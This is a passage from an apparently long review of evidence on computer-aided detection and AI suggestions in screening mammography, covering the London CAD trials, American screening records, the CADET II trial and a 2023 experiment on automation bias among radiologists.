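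Odds make it easier to compare a difference in recall rates near 90% with one near 50%. For correctly marked cancers, the odds of recall were 81 to 19 with CAD and 90 to 10 without, so the CAD group's odds were 0.47 times the unaided group's. The ratio was 0.58 for cancers with prompts in the wrong area, 0.47 and 0.58 for the two kinds of normal mammogram, and 0.31 for cancers without prompts. The CAD group's odds of recall were therefore about half the unaided group's in every category except cancers without prompts, where they were lower still. However, excluding the six doubtful cancers raises that ratio from 0.31 to 0.42, close to the 0.47 for correctly marked cancers.

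By this rough calculation on averages, general reluctance could account for much of the 25-point gap. Using CAD might have caused the reluctance, or those 20 people might just read mammograms that way. Comparing the groups' unaided readings from the original trial could have helped to settle this, at least for the 31 readers who had been in it, but the 2004 paper does not make that comparison.

Another weakness is the small number of cancers. Nine had no prompts, or five after the exclusions. The significance tests compared the two groups of readers, so they are evidence that the groups differed on these particular cancers, but much weaker evidence of how readers would respond to others.

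Both groups saw the same mammograms, so the artificial mix of cases is less of a problem for comparing them than for estimating the size of the effect. The readers with CAD had learned in the trial that the software caught most cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds of them. The overall fall from 68% to 52% therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen in a clinic, as the break-even rule also implies.

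### The same readers with and without CAD

The original trial's data allowed readers to be compared with themselves, which avoids the problem of unlike groups. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) split the trial's results by whether CAD had marked the cancer. Readers missed 12.4% of correctly marked cancers with CAD and 14.0% without it. For the other cancers, they missed 59.4% with CAD and 57.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial found no overall effect because a gain of 1.6 points on three-quarters of the cancers and a loss of 2.3 points on the rest come to a net gain of only about half a point.

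Readers were also inconsistent. In 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings, or 14%, the same reader reached different verdicts on the same woman with cancer. Of these changes, 220 were for the better with CAD and 202 for the worse. Much of this is probably the ordinary variation one would get by asking anyone to read a difficult mammogram twice. But the direction depended on the software:

| | Better with CAD | Worse with CAD |
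|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer | 147 | 113 |
| CAD missed the cancer | 73 | 89 |

The odds that a change was for the worse were 1.58 times as high when CAD had missed the cancer (p = 0.027). That test treats every change as independent, although the same 50 people made all of them on the same 60 cancers. An analysis that compared cancers instead of single decisions gave a p-value of 0.045. These results are limited evidence of harm from missed prompts.

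The effect on healthy women was clearer. When CAD placed no prompts on a normal mammogram, readers wrongly recalled 9.7% of the women when they used CAD and 15.5% when they didn't. A printout without prompts evidently made readers more willing to clear these women, which was the right decision.

Recall decisions do not show what readers noticed, so the group went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked suspicious areas. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist had identified 82 signs of cancer on these mammograms. When using CAD, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark signs that CAD had not correctly marked, and 1.6 points more likely to mark signs that it had. Both effects were statistically significant.

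The forms also showed that about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong spot, 196 with CAD and 196 without. This makes it more believable that unaided readers in the 2004 experiment recalled women whose cancers they could not see.

The estimated loss of about five points is safer than the estimate of 25, because each reader served as their own comparison. It might still be too low for cancers without any prompts, since the trial had only one or two of those in each set of 60 mammograms. In most of the cases where CAD failed, it had still put a prompt somewhere, which gave the reader a reason to keep looking.

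American researchers found an effect in the same direction. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, with and without CAD. The medical news outlet Patient Care reported that when the software did not mark a visible lesion, the radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without it. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists the same mammograms with different rates of correct and false marks. According to Alberdi and colleagues, less accurate prompting made the radiologists miss more cancers in areas without prompts. The same radiologists read under each condition, so differences between two groups of readers can't explain the result, although seven is a small number.

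### Less searching or false reassurance

In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues thought that readers might be disengaging in both ways, by searching less and by taking the absence of a prompt as reassurance about something they had already noticed.

The evidence for reassurance is better, mainly because researchers watched it happen. They spent about a month in total observing readers in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. One reader said that without the prompt she would probably not have recalled a woman, but that now she probably would. Others cited the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall a woman. The manufacturer had designed CAD to direct attention, but these readers used it to help interpret what they saw.

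The trial's results for healthy women fit this too. Readers graded their verdicts from "recall" to "no recall", with two intermediate options for cases they wanted to discuss. With CAD, they tended to shift towards "no recall" for healthy women they had been unsure about. However, doubtful verdicts are the most likely to change on a second reading, and the researchers did not find the same systematic shift for women with cancer.

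Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence that readers searched less, in either the trial or the follow-up experiments. They had little chance of finding any, because nobody recorded where the readers looked. Eye-tracking can record this, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a study in which false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched.

In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that a reader who expects prompts may provisionally clear a borderline case on the first look, planning to reconsider if CAD marks it. Without CAD, the same reader might have recalled the woman at once. The outcome depends on the prompt, even though the reader follows the prescribed order and never reverses a decision because a prompt is missing. If readers then dismissed some of the correct prompts, this could also explain some of the general reluctance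 in the 2004 table.

The device's labelling included a warning that users should not be put off investigating a finding because the software had failed to mark it. This advice is difficult to follow and not obviously right. There were so many false prompts that a mammogram without any was unusual, and it was usually normal, so readers had reason to give the absence of prompts some weight. But CAD tended to miss the cancers that readers also found hard to detect, so the absence of prompts was falsely reassuring when they most needed a second opinion.

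### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned again to the trial of 50 readers to ask whether CAD affected better and weaker readers differently. Taylor and colleagues had looked for such a difference and found none.

The analysis gives each cancer a difficulty, d, which is the share of the 50 readers who missed it when reading unaided. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because everybody recalled them. Each reader gets a score for discriminating ability, s, also from their unaided readings:

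s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. A reader with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85% scores 0.60. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two regression models, one with CAD and one without, to estimate the chance that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d. They subtracted the second estimate from the first to get the estimated impact of CAD for each combination of s and d. They plotted these impacts on a map and used it to choose dividing lines at s = 0.65 for readers and d = 0.5 for cancers. Finally, they used the readers' actual decisions to compare sensitivity on either side of the lines.

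CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points (interval 3.4 to 25.7).

It makes sense that the best readers could lose more from using CAD, because they found 40% of the harder cancers unaided, while the other readers found 29%. CAD correctly marked only four of the 15 harder cancers. The less discriminating readers found 90% of the easier cancers unaided, so even a perfect tool could not have helped them much with those.

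The loss of 0.145 comes from far fewer decisions than the gain of 0.016. Six readers judging 15 cancers make 90 decisions. Of the 89 on record, 36 were correct without CAD, and a fall of 0.145 means about 13 fewer correct decisions. The gain among the other 44 readers means about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000.

The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because Povyakalo and colleagues drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest, and ordinary intervals don't adjust for that. They rightly call the analysis exploratory. With six people in the group, one or two who happened to perform badly with CAD could account for much of the result.

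Regression to the mean is another concern, because people who come top in one test usually do a little worse in the next, whatever the conditions. The six were classed as the most discriminating partly on their unaided readings, and the analysis then compared those same readings with the ones they made using CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak grounds for assuming no correlation.

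The 2008 analysis of individual signs had dealt with this better, by scoring readers and signs on both sets of readings together. It still estimated a loss for the best 10% to 20% of readers, on signs of about medium difficulty. CAD had correctly marked those signs, so missing prompts cannot explain the loss. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract very good readers, or that such readers have seen so many false prompts that a prompt on a doubtful spot makes them less suspicious of it. The 2013 analysis does not settle the matter either, since the loss among the six was not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at the cancers CAD had marked and those it had missed.

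## Computer-aided detection in routine screening: American records and a British trial

The London experiments used small sets of selected mammograms, so they could not show how CAD performs in a clinic. Meanwhile, American radiologists were using it on millions of women, and researchers could look up which of those women turned out to have cancer. All the software in these studies predates deep learning, so the results are no guide to the accuracy of current AI support. However, anyone measuring how current AI support affects readers faces many of the same problems.

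### Approval, payment and spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Congress then required Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008, they report, radiologists used CAD for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare.

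The timing suggests that payment drove the spread of computer-aided detection. Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year. The move from film to digital images also helped, because staff no longer had to scan each film for the software.

Early evidence for CAD came mostly from laboratory studies of how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. These studies measured m in the break-even rule, but not G or L, which depend on what readers do with the marks.

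### Seven facilities before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a large study of everyday use in 2007. They had records of 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, all choosing the same R2 ImageChecker that the British researchers tested. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, reports the main results for the seven:

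| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The biopsy rate also rose by about a fifth. A three-point fall in specificity means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and a change of that size in so many examinations is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for cancer are much less certain, because the seven facilities screened only 156 women with cancer after they adopted CAD. The change in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer found, whereas the Dutch second readers recalled between six and seven healthy women for each additional cancer they found.

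Most radiologists who commented disagreed with the study. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2007) replied that accuracy had fallen because of false positives, not because readers found fewer cancers. It added that newer software might do better, and that the study's design could not show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed without CAD. These points are fair, but the College conceded that there were more false alarms.

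Other critics pointed out that the radiologists who used CAD had less experience and the women they screened were at lower risk than those at the other 36 facilities. These differences weaken the comparison between facilities, but they don't explain why specificity fell at the same seven facilities after they adopted CAD. Inexperience with the software could explain the fall. Fenton answered that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, that leaving out the first three months hardly changed the results, and that he and his colleagues saw no sign of the effect fading.

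The hardest dispute was over DCIS, which made up 37.4% of the cancers found with CAD, up from 28.1% without it. Stephen Feig, a professor of radiology, saw this as a benefit because he expected most of these cancers to become invasive. Andy Smith of Hologic, which owned the software's maker, objected that Fenton and colleagues had treated earlier detection as a harm. Fenton replied that many of these cancers might never have caused problems, or that ordinary screening would have caught them in time.

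Ridley's figures also imply that radiologists found fewer invasive cancers with CAD, 2.63 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 2.98 before, though the fall was not statistically significant. CAD marks microcalcifications, the usual sign of DCIS, much more reliably than masses or distortions. If readers relied on the prompts, one would expect them to find more of what CAD marks well and less of what it marks badly. The results fit that pattern, but there were too few cancers for this to be more than a hint.

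Carl D'Orsi, a radiologist and co-author of the study, said radiologists should read the whole mammogram before they look at the marks, and should never drop a finding because CAD did not mark it. The device's label gives the same warning. One radiologist said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection* that nobody knew how widespread misuse was. If misuse was common, it might explain the poor results, but it would not be a defence of CAD as it was used in practice.

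A study from one practice in Charlotte seemed to contradict Fenton and colleagues. The practice's nine mammography specialists had read every screening mammogram twice until 2003, then switched to one reader with CAD. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer aided detection* reports that the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 81.4% and recalled 10.2% of women, while the pair reached 88% and recalled 11.9%. In *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the study's author, Gromet, says that CAD seemed to give a benefit comparable to double reading. His figures cover 231,221 mammograms, so chance is a smaller worry than the readers' growing experience. The same nine specialists had some years more experience when they used CAD, and a simple comparison over time cannot separate that from the software's effect.

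Fenton, Abraham and colleagues later repeated the American analysis with more than 1.6 million film mammograms from seven states. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that specificity was again lower with CAD and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar.

### Digital mammograms with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film by then. They used 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Of these, 495,818 were read with CAD. They linked the records to cancer registries and identified 3,159 women whose cancer was diagnosed within a year of the examination and before the next screen.

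| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.10. If sensitivity without CAD is 87.3%, this interval corresponds to a sensitivity with CAD of about 80% to 88%. The results are therefore consistent with a loss of seven points, but not with a gain of much more than one. They do not support the most optimistic estimate in the literature, which Lehman and colleagues quote as a 20% improvement.

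CAD no longer led to the extra false alarms seen in the 2007 study. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss most of its marks. Dismissing most marks would mean fewer needless recalls for healthy women, but it would also make the correct marks less useful. Radiologists again found more DCIS with CAD than without it (1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations, compared with 0.9), and about as many invasive cancers.

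The two groups of women differed in ways that could affect sensitivity. In 73% of the examinations with CAD, the woman's last mammogram was about a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of those without CAD. A shorter gap leaves less time for a cancer to grow, so the cancers in the CAD group may have been smaller and harder to detect. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the gap, age and several other factors, but could not adjust for anything the registries did not record.

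### Radiologists who read both ways

Differences between radiologists could also distort the comparison. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did, and 107 sometimes did, often because only some of the sites where they worked had it. Lehman and colleagues compared these 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to their own readings without it. Sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Specificity hardly changed, at 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without, so greater reluctance to recall women explains little of the drop in sensitivity.

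This is the only result from ordinary practice in which the same radiologists missed significantly more cancers with CAD than without it, and disengagement is an obvious explanation. The result concerned Lehman and colleagues, who cited the laboratory finding that readers more often overlook cancers when CAD fails to mark them. They also advised caution because the result came from a subgroup.

One reason for caution is that the result rests on few missed cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 examinations without CAD. At about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, roughly 230 of the women had cancer, and the radiologists wrongly cleared about 24 of them. At their error rate with CAD, they would have cleared about 38, so the estimate depends on a difference of about 14 women. It also depends disproportionately on a minority of the radiologists, because half of them used CAD for at least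 93% of their examinations and contributed few unaided readings each.

Comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without CAD does not make the mammograms comparable. Sites with CAD might have had different patients or equipment, and radiologists might have used CAD more often for difficult examinations. The analysis adjusted for the woman's age, the time since her last mammogram and her ethnicity, but not for the year of the examination. If many radiologists switched to CAD as it spread, the unaided examinations would also tend to be earlier than those read with CAD.

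The loss also seems too large to be explained only by cancers the software failed to mark. That explanation assumes that radiologists did equally well with and without CAD on the cancers it marked. If the software marked three-quarters of all cancers, an overall loss of 6.3 points would require a loss of 25 points on the rest. If it marked nearly nine in ten, the loss on the rest would have to exceed 50 points. The estimated loss in the London trial was 2.3 points. Readers who searched less carefully everywhere could also have missed marked cancers, by overlooking them and then dismissing the marks, but the records cannot confirm this.

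The American records don't show whether CAD marked each missed cancer, so they can't test whether missed prompts caused the extra misses. If they did, most of the extra misses should be among unmarked cancers. If the extra misses are spread evenly over marked and unmarked cancers, the cause is more likely to be something about the sites or the women.

Lehman and colleagues concluded that insurers were paying for a technology with no established benefit. In an accompanying editorial, Fenton agreed and argued that Medicare should stop covering it (Imaging Technology News, 2015).

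### Thousands of false marks for one extra cancer

Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. A radiologist who finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women unaided would then find five or six. Among the same 1,000 women, the software would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per mammogram. To find the one extra cancer, the radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the rest.

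For a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year, this means finding five extra cancers and reviewing 10,000 to 20,000 false marks. The software also marks cancers the radiologist has already seen, which may build some trust in it but doesn't help those women. Even if it correctly marks five cancers per 1,000 women, only about one mark in 400 to 800 is on a cancer.

Radiologists cannot act on every such mark. If they recalled a woman for one in every hundred false marks, recalls would rise by 20 to 40 per 1,000 women. The increase at Fenton's seven facilities was about 30, so radiologists there were probably already dismissing about 99% of the false marks. Anyone who dismisses marks all day will find it hard to act on the rare one that points to a cancer they missed, particularly since overlooked cancers tend not to look much like cancer.

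The London researchers observed that readers who distrust the marks may still find their absence reassuring. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test on 120 mammograms in which CAD placed an average of 2.8 marks per mammogram and left only 18% of those from women without cancer unmarked. Earlier readers had missed all 31 cancers in the test, and CAD marked only 16 of them. A reader who has learned to discount marks but trust their absence gets little help from correct marks and may still be misled when CAD fails to mark a cancer.

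CAD nevertheless helped the 19 radiologists in that test, who recognised cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the 31 cancers with CAD and 32.2% without it. Their recall rate for women who had no cancer also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. Readers evidently can use the marks to find cancers that others have overlooked, but in ordinary screening a seven-point increase would mean about 70 more false alarms per 1,000 women.

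The AI system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used flagged far fewer healthy women, so a reader has better reason to take a flag seriously and also to trust the system when it flags nothing.

### One reader with CAD or two readers

In Britain, the practical question was whether CAD could replace the second reader. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues tested this in CADET II, a randomised trial of 31,057 women at three English screening centres, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). The researchers assigned one small group to double reading, another to a single reader with CAD, and 28 in every 30 women to both.

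This arrangement allowed the researchers to compare the two methods on the same women, which is far more efficient than comparing separate groups because a woman's cancer status doesn't depend on how her mammogram is read. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) lists the readers as 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight radiographers. According to NEJM Clinician, a third reader or a pair of readers settled disagreements in double reading.

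Among women whose mammograms had both kinds of reading, the trial found 227 cancers. One reader with CAD found 198 of them (87.2%) and two readers found 199 (87.7%). The reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women and the two readers 3.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading with computer-aided detection* (2010) adds that both methods led to recall for 170 of the cancers, which makes it possible to fill in the rest:

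| | Two readers recalled | Two readers cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader with CAD recalled | 170 | 28 | 198 |
| One reader with CAD cleared | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 199 | 28 | 227 |

The number of cancers missed by both methods is zero because the count includes only cancers that at least one method found. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that both sensitivities are too high, because they did not yet have full data on interval cancers. Adding cancers that both methods missed would lower both percentages but leave the difference of one cancer unchanged.

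The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers but differed on 57, a quarter of the total. Two people with an arbitrator missed 28 cancers that one person with CAD found. CAD may account for some of those 28, but a third human reader would also have found some of them. With 57 disagreements, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from seven percentage points in favour of double reading to six in favour of CAD.

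CADET II had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it cannot directly show whether the software helped. The English CO-OPS records allow an indirect estimate, because first readers in them found 91% of the cancers that double reading found. At that rate, a single unaided reader in CADET II would have found about 181 cancers, 17 fewer than the readers with CAD. That would be eight percentage points below double reading, just outside the rough interval. So CAD probably helped these readers, unless they were better than typical first readers or more careful because they were in a trial.

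If CAD did help the trial's readers, it may be because they were better prepared than American radiologists. They had four days of training, including two practising on old films. The software also marked a large share of the cancers in the trial, about 88% when each type is weighted by how common it was. It marked all those that appeared as microcalcifications, 87% of masses, 80% of asymmetric densities and half of the distortions. If m, the share of cancers marked, is 0.88 and readers detect five percentage points fewer of the unmarked cancers, they need to detect only 0.7 points more of the marked ones to break even. The true m would be lower, since the calculation leaves out cancers that both methods missed.

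Double reading led to recall for more of the cancers that appeared as distortions, the type CAD most often failed to mark. That fits with readers relying on the prompts, but distortions made up only 6% of the cancers, around 14 women. Two readers may also be better than one at noticing a faint distortion.

CADET II did not lead the British programme to replace its second readers. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, calculated the costs per 1,000 women in a unit of average size. Removing one reader saved £1,176 in reading time, but extra recalls cost £764 and equipment, maintenance and training cost £664, so CAD was about £250 more expensive overall. It would have saved money if every reader had been a radiologist, but nearly half of British readers were less expensive staff. Gilbert suggested adding arbitration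 to CAD to keep recalls down, but the programme would then have to pay for some second opinions.

Azavedo's systematic review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether one radiologist with CAD did as well as two without it.

### What sequential studies leave out

Much of the favourable evidence for CAD came from sequential studies, in which a radiologist records a verdict without CAD, then immediately looks at CAD's marks and records another. Researchers count any cancers the radiologist adds at the second step as CAD's contribution. One of the studies behind the 20% estimate used this design.

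In this design, the same person judges the same mammogram twice, minutes apart, so differences between readers or patients cannot affect the result. The researchers can also see exactly which marks changed a verdict. But the radiologist gives the unaided verdict before seeing the marks, so seeing them cannot make that verdict worse. If the radiologist may only add recalls at the second step, as the instructions for CAD intend, sensitivity cannot fall.

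The unaided verdict may also differ from what the radiologist would have decided if CAD had not been available. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, but finds only 76 when she knows the software will check her work. The software's marks then lead her to three more. A sequential study would record an improvement from 76 to 79, although she would have found 80 on her own. Having to write down the first verdict might equally make her more careful than usual, and then the study would underestimate what CAD adds in a clinic.

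Elodia Cole of the Medical University of South Carolina and colleagues used the sequential order in a large reader study. The images came from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), an American trial that had not used CAD. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes two tests, each with 300 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Fourteen radiologists used an iCAD product, and 15 others used a newer version of the R2 ImageChecker.

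With the marks, average sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% for the iCAD software and from 51% to 53% for R2, while specificity fell by one or two percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The radiologists left their rating unchanged in about 98% of cases.

The software was more sensitive than the radiologists using it, at 75% for iCAD and 73% for R2, compared with 51% and 53% for the radiologists. The radiologists must therefore have cleared at least a fifth of the women with cancer even though the software had detected it. A more sensitive program would not have helped much, because the radiologists were already dismissing so many correct marks.

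Eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly, which is more than one would expect by chance. Cole and colleagues found no link between improvement and inexperience. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the mammogram twice, since a reader could notice something new on a second look even without marks. A group that took a second look without CAD would have shown how large this effect was.

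The DMIST study is good evidence that these readers rarely changed their minds once they had formed an opinion, but it doesn't establish that CAD is harmless, because the order of reading protected them from the most direct source of harm. The London trial and the American records could show harm, since they compared CAD with readings in which the radiologist had no software to rely on. In the American records, though, any harm from CAD is hard to separate from the effects of differences between sites, years and women.

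Studies of routine screening can also miss a benefit. AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reported that Robert Nishikawa, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told a congress that year that most evaluations of CAD were invalid and that the best users could hope for was to find cancers earlier. If CAD allows radiologists to find some cancers one screen sooner, they find more in the first round. Those cancers are then absent from later rounds, so the count drops back towards the rate at which new cancers develop, even though women continue to benefit from earlier treatment. Lehman and colleagues' finding of equal detection rates with and without CAD is therefore compatible with some benefit.

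A trial that avoided most of these problems would randomly assign women to reading with or without CAD, record which cancers the software marked, and follow all of them long enough to count interval cancers. Fenton and colleagues estimated that reliably measuring the effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, or about 24 times the number of women in CADET II.

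## The 2023 experiment with deliberately wrong AI suggestions

CAD marked places on an image and left the overall assessment to the radiologist. Software can also suggest an overall assessment for the radiologist to accept or reject. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how radiologists rated mammograms when that suggestion was wrong. Reviews from 2026 still cite the result, sometimes for a claim it cannot support.

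### Ten right suggestions, then a mixture

Dratsch, a radiologist at University Hospital Cologne, and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was helping them, but the researchers had simulated it. Its display appeared to load and evaluate each mammogram, then showed a heat map that could be turned off.

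The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 28 were correct and 12 were wrong.

The researchers divided the radiologists into three groups by experience. The groups had read mammograms for an average of five months, 13 months and nearly 11 years, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), from the patient website Breastcancer.org, puts the first group's experience at two months at most. Both figures describe beginners, but they may have been new only to mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) lists their average experience as 2.8 years, presumably in radiology as a whole.

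The table shows how often each group chose the correct category:

| | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference in performance between right and wrong suggestions was statistically significant in every group. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well.

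The last column is based on few ratings. Its percentages match 24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55 correct ratings, which suggests that the analysis counted 11 wrong suggestions per reader instead of 12. If so, the published mean and standard deviation for the five very experienced radiologists fit only one set of scores: four, four, five, six and six correct out of 11.

### Telling good advice from bad

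A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Based on the percentages in the table, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of those 40, the moderately experienced on about 64% and the very experienced on about 71%. So only the very experienced group did as well as someone who copied every suggestion.

The inexperienced readers had trouble telling which suggestions to reject. They gave a wrong category in 20% of cases where the suggestion was right, and the correct category in 20% of cases where it was wrong. For the very experienced readers, these figures were 18% and 46%.

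The inexperienced readers may have followed fewer than 80% of the wrong suggestions, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. To measure the suggestions' influence more directly, Dratsch and colleagues calculated a "degree of bias", which was higher for readers who followed the suggestions more. When the suggested category was too high, the average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers' score was significantly higher than each of the others, but only just in the comparison with the moderately experienced (p = 0.044). Individual scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.8 among the inexperienced.

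A category that is too high makes a mammogram look more suspicious than it is, so following it is an error of commission. The clearest difference between beginners and experts was therefore in false alarms. The study's abstract does not report a corresponding difference for categories that were too low, which could lead a reader to miss a cancer.

Inexperienced readers also had little confidence in themselves. Diagnostic Imaging reports that, on ten-point scales, their median rating was nine for the AI's accuracy and two for their own BI-RADS assessments. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this lack of confidence may have made these readers more likely to follow wrong suggestions. That seems right, but someone who trusts the software that much and themselves that little has good reason to defer. By the calculation above, these readers would have scored higher by always deferring. Their mistake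 was partly that they rated the AI's accuracy too highly, since 12 of its 50 suggestions were wrong.

Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' concern that radiologists who come to trust AI might "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them." That would be disengagement, but the experiment cannot show whether readers searched the mammograms less or searched them properly and then deferred to the AI. Average reading time fell during the session, but readers may have been getting used to unfamiliar software.

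### The missing unaided reading

The radiologists never rated these mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions they would have rated correctly on their own. The gap between the two columns of percentages therefore combines three things:

gap = G + L + D

Here G is how much right suggestions improved on unaided reading, and L is how much wrong suggestions worsened it. They correspond to the gain and loss in the break-even rule, but are measured in correct categories instead of cancers found. D, the difference in difficulty, is how much better the readers would have done unaided on the mammograms with right suggestions than on the others.

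For the inexperienced readers the gap is 60 percentage points. Each row below makes a different assumption about their unaided reading, and all three fit the published figures:

| Unaided, mammograms with right suggestions | Unaided, mammograms with wrong suggestions | G | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| 65% | 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | 30% | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The harm from wrong suggestions could be 55 points or 10. The last row is conceivable for beginners who have to choose the exact category. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* points out that radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS categories, especially category 3.

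There is some evidence that the suggestions influenced the radiologists. When the suggestions were right, radiologists with a few months' experience matched specialists with more than ten years, which they would not normally do. The simplest explanation is that the suggestions helped them, although those mammograms might have been easy enough for everyone to classify. The bias scores are better evidence because they show readers moving towards the suggested category. But if the researchers chose plausible wrong categories, some readers would have made the same mistakes without the suggestions.

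Showing the same case with right and wrong advice removes D. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, did this with breast-imaging cases. The trainees' BI-RADS assessments were correct 72.7% of the time with right advice and 62.0% with wrong advice, a difference with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 22 points. Their decisions about what to do next were correct 84.0% of the time with right advice and 67.3% with wrong advice. These gaps are far smaller than 60 points, but the readers, cases and scoring were all different, so D may explain only part of the contrast.

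To separate G from L, researchers also need unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of unaided readings and 23% of readings with AI, while very experienced readers did so in 63% of both. This is direct evidence that false marks harm inexperienced readers' accuracy, though each group made only 30 readings per condition. Eye-tracking researchers have since made similar comparisons for mammograms using real software.

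### Wrong categories and missed cancers

Some BI-RADS errors would make no difference to the woman, such as confusing 4 with 5, or 1 with 2 (a harmless finding). But a reader who chooses 2 instead of 4 may miss a cancer, and the reverse error may send a healthy woman for a biopsy. The percentages in the first table count all these errors equally, so they cannot be converted into sensitivity or a number of missed cancers.

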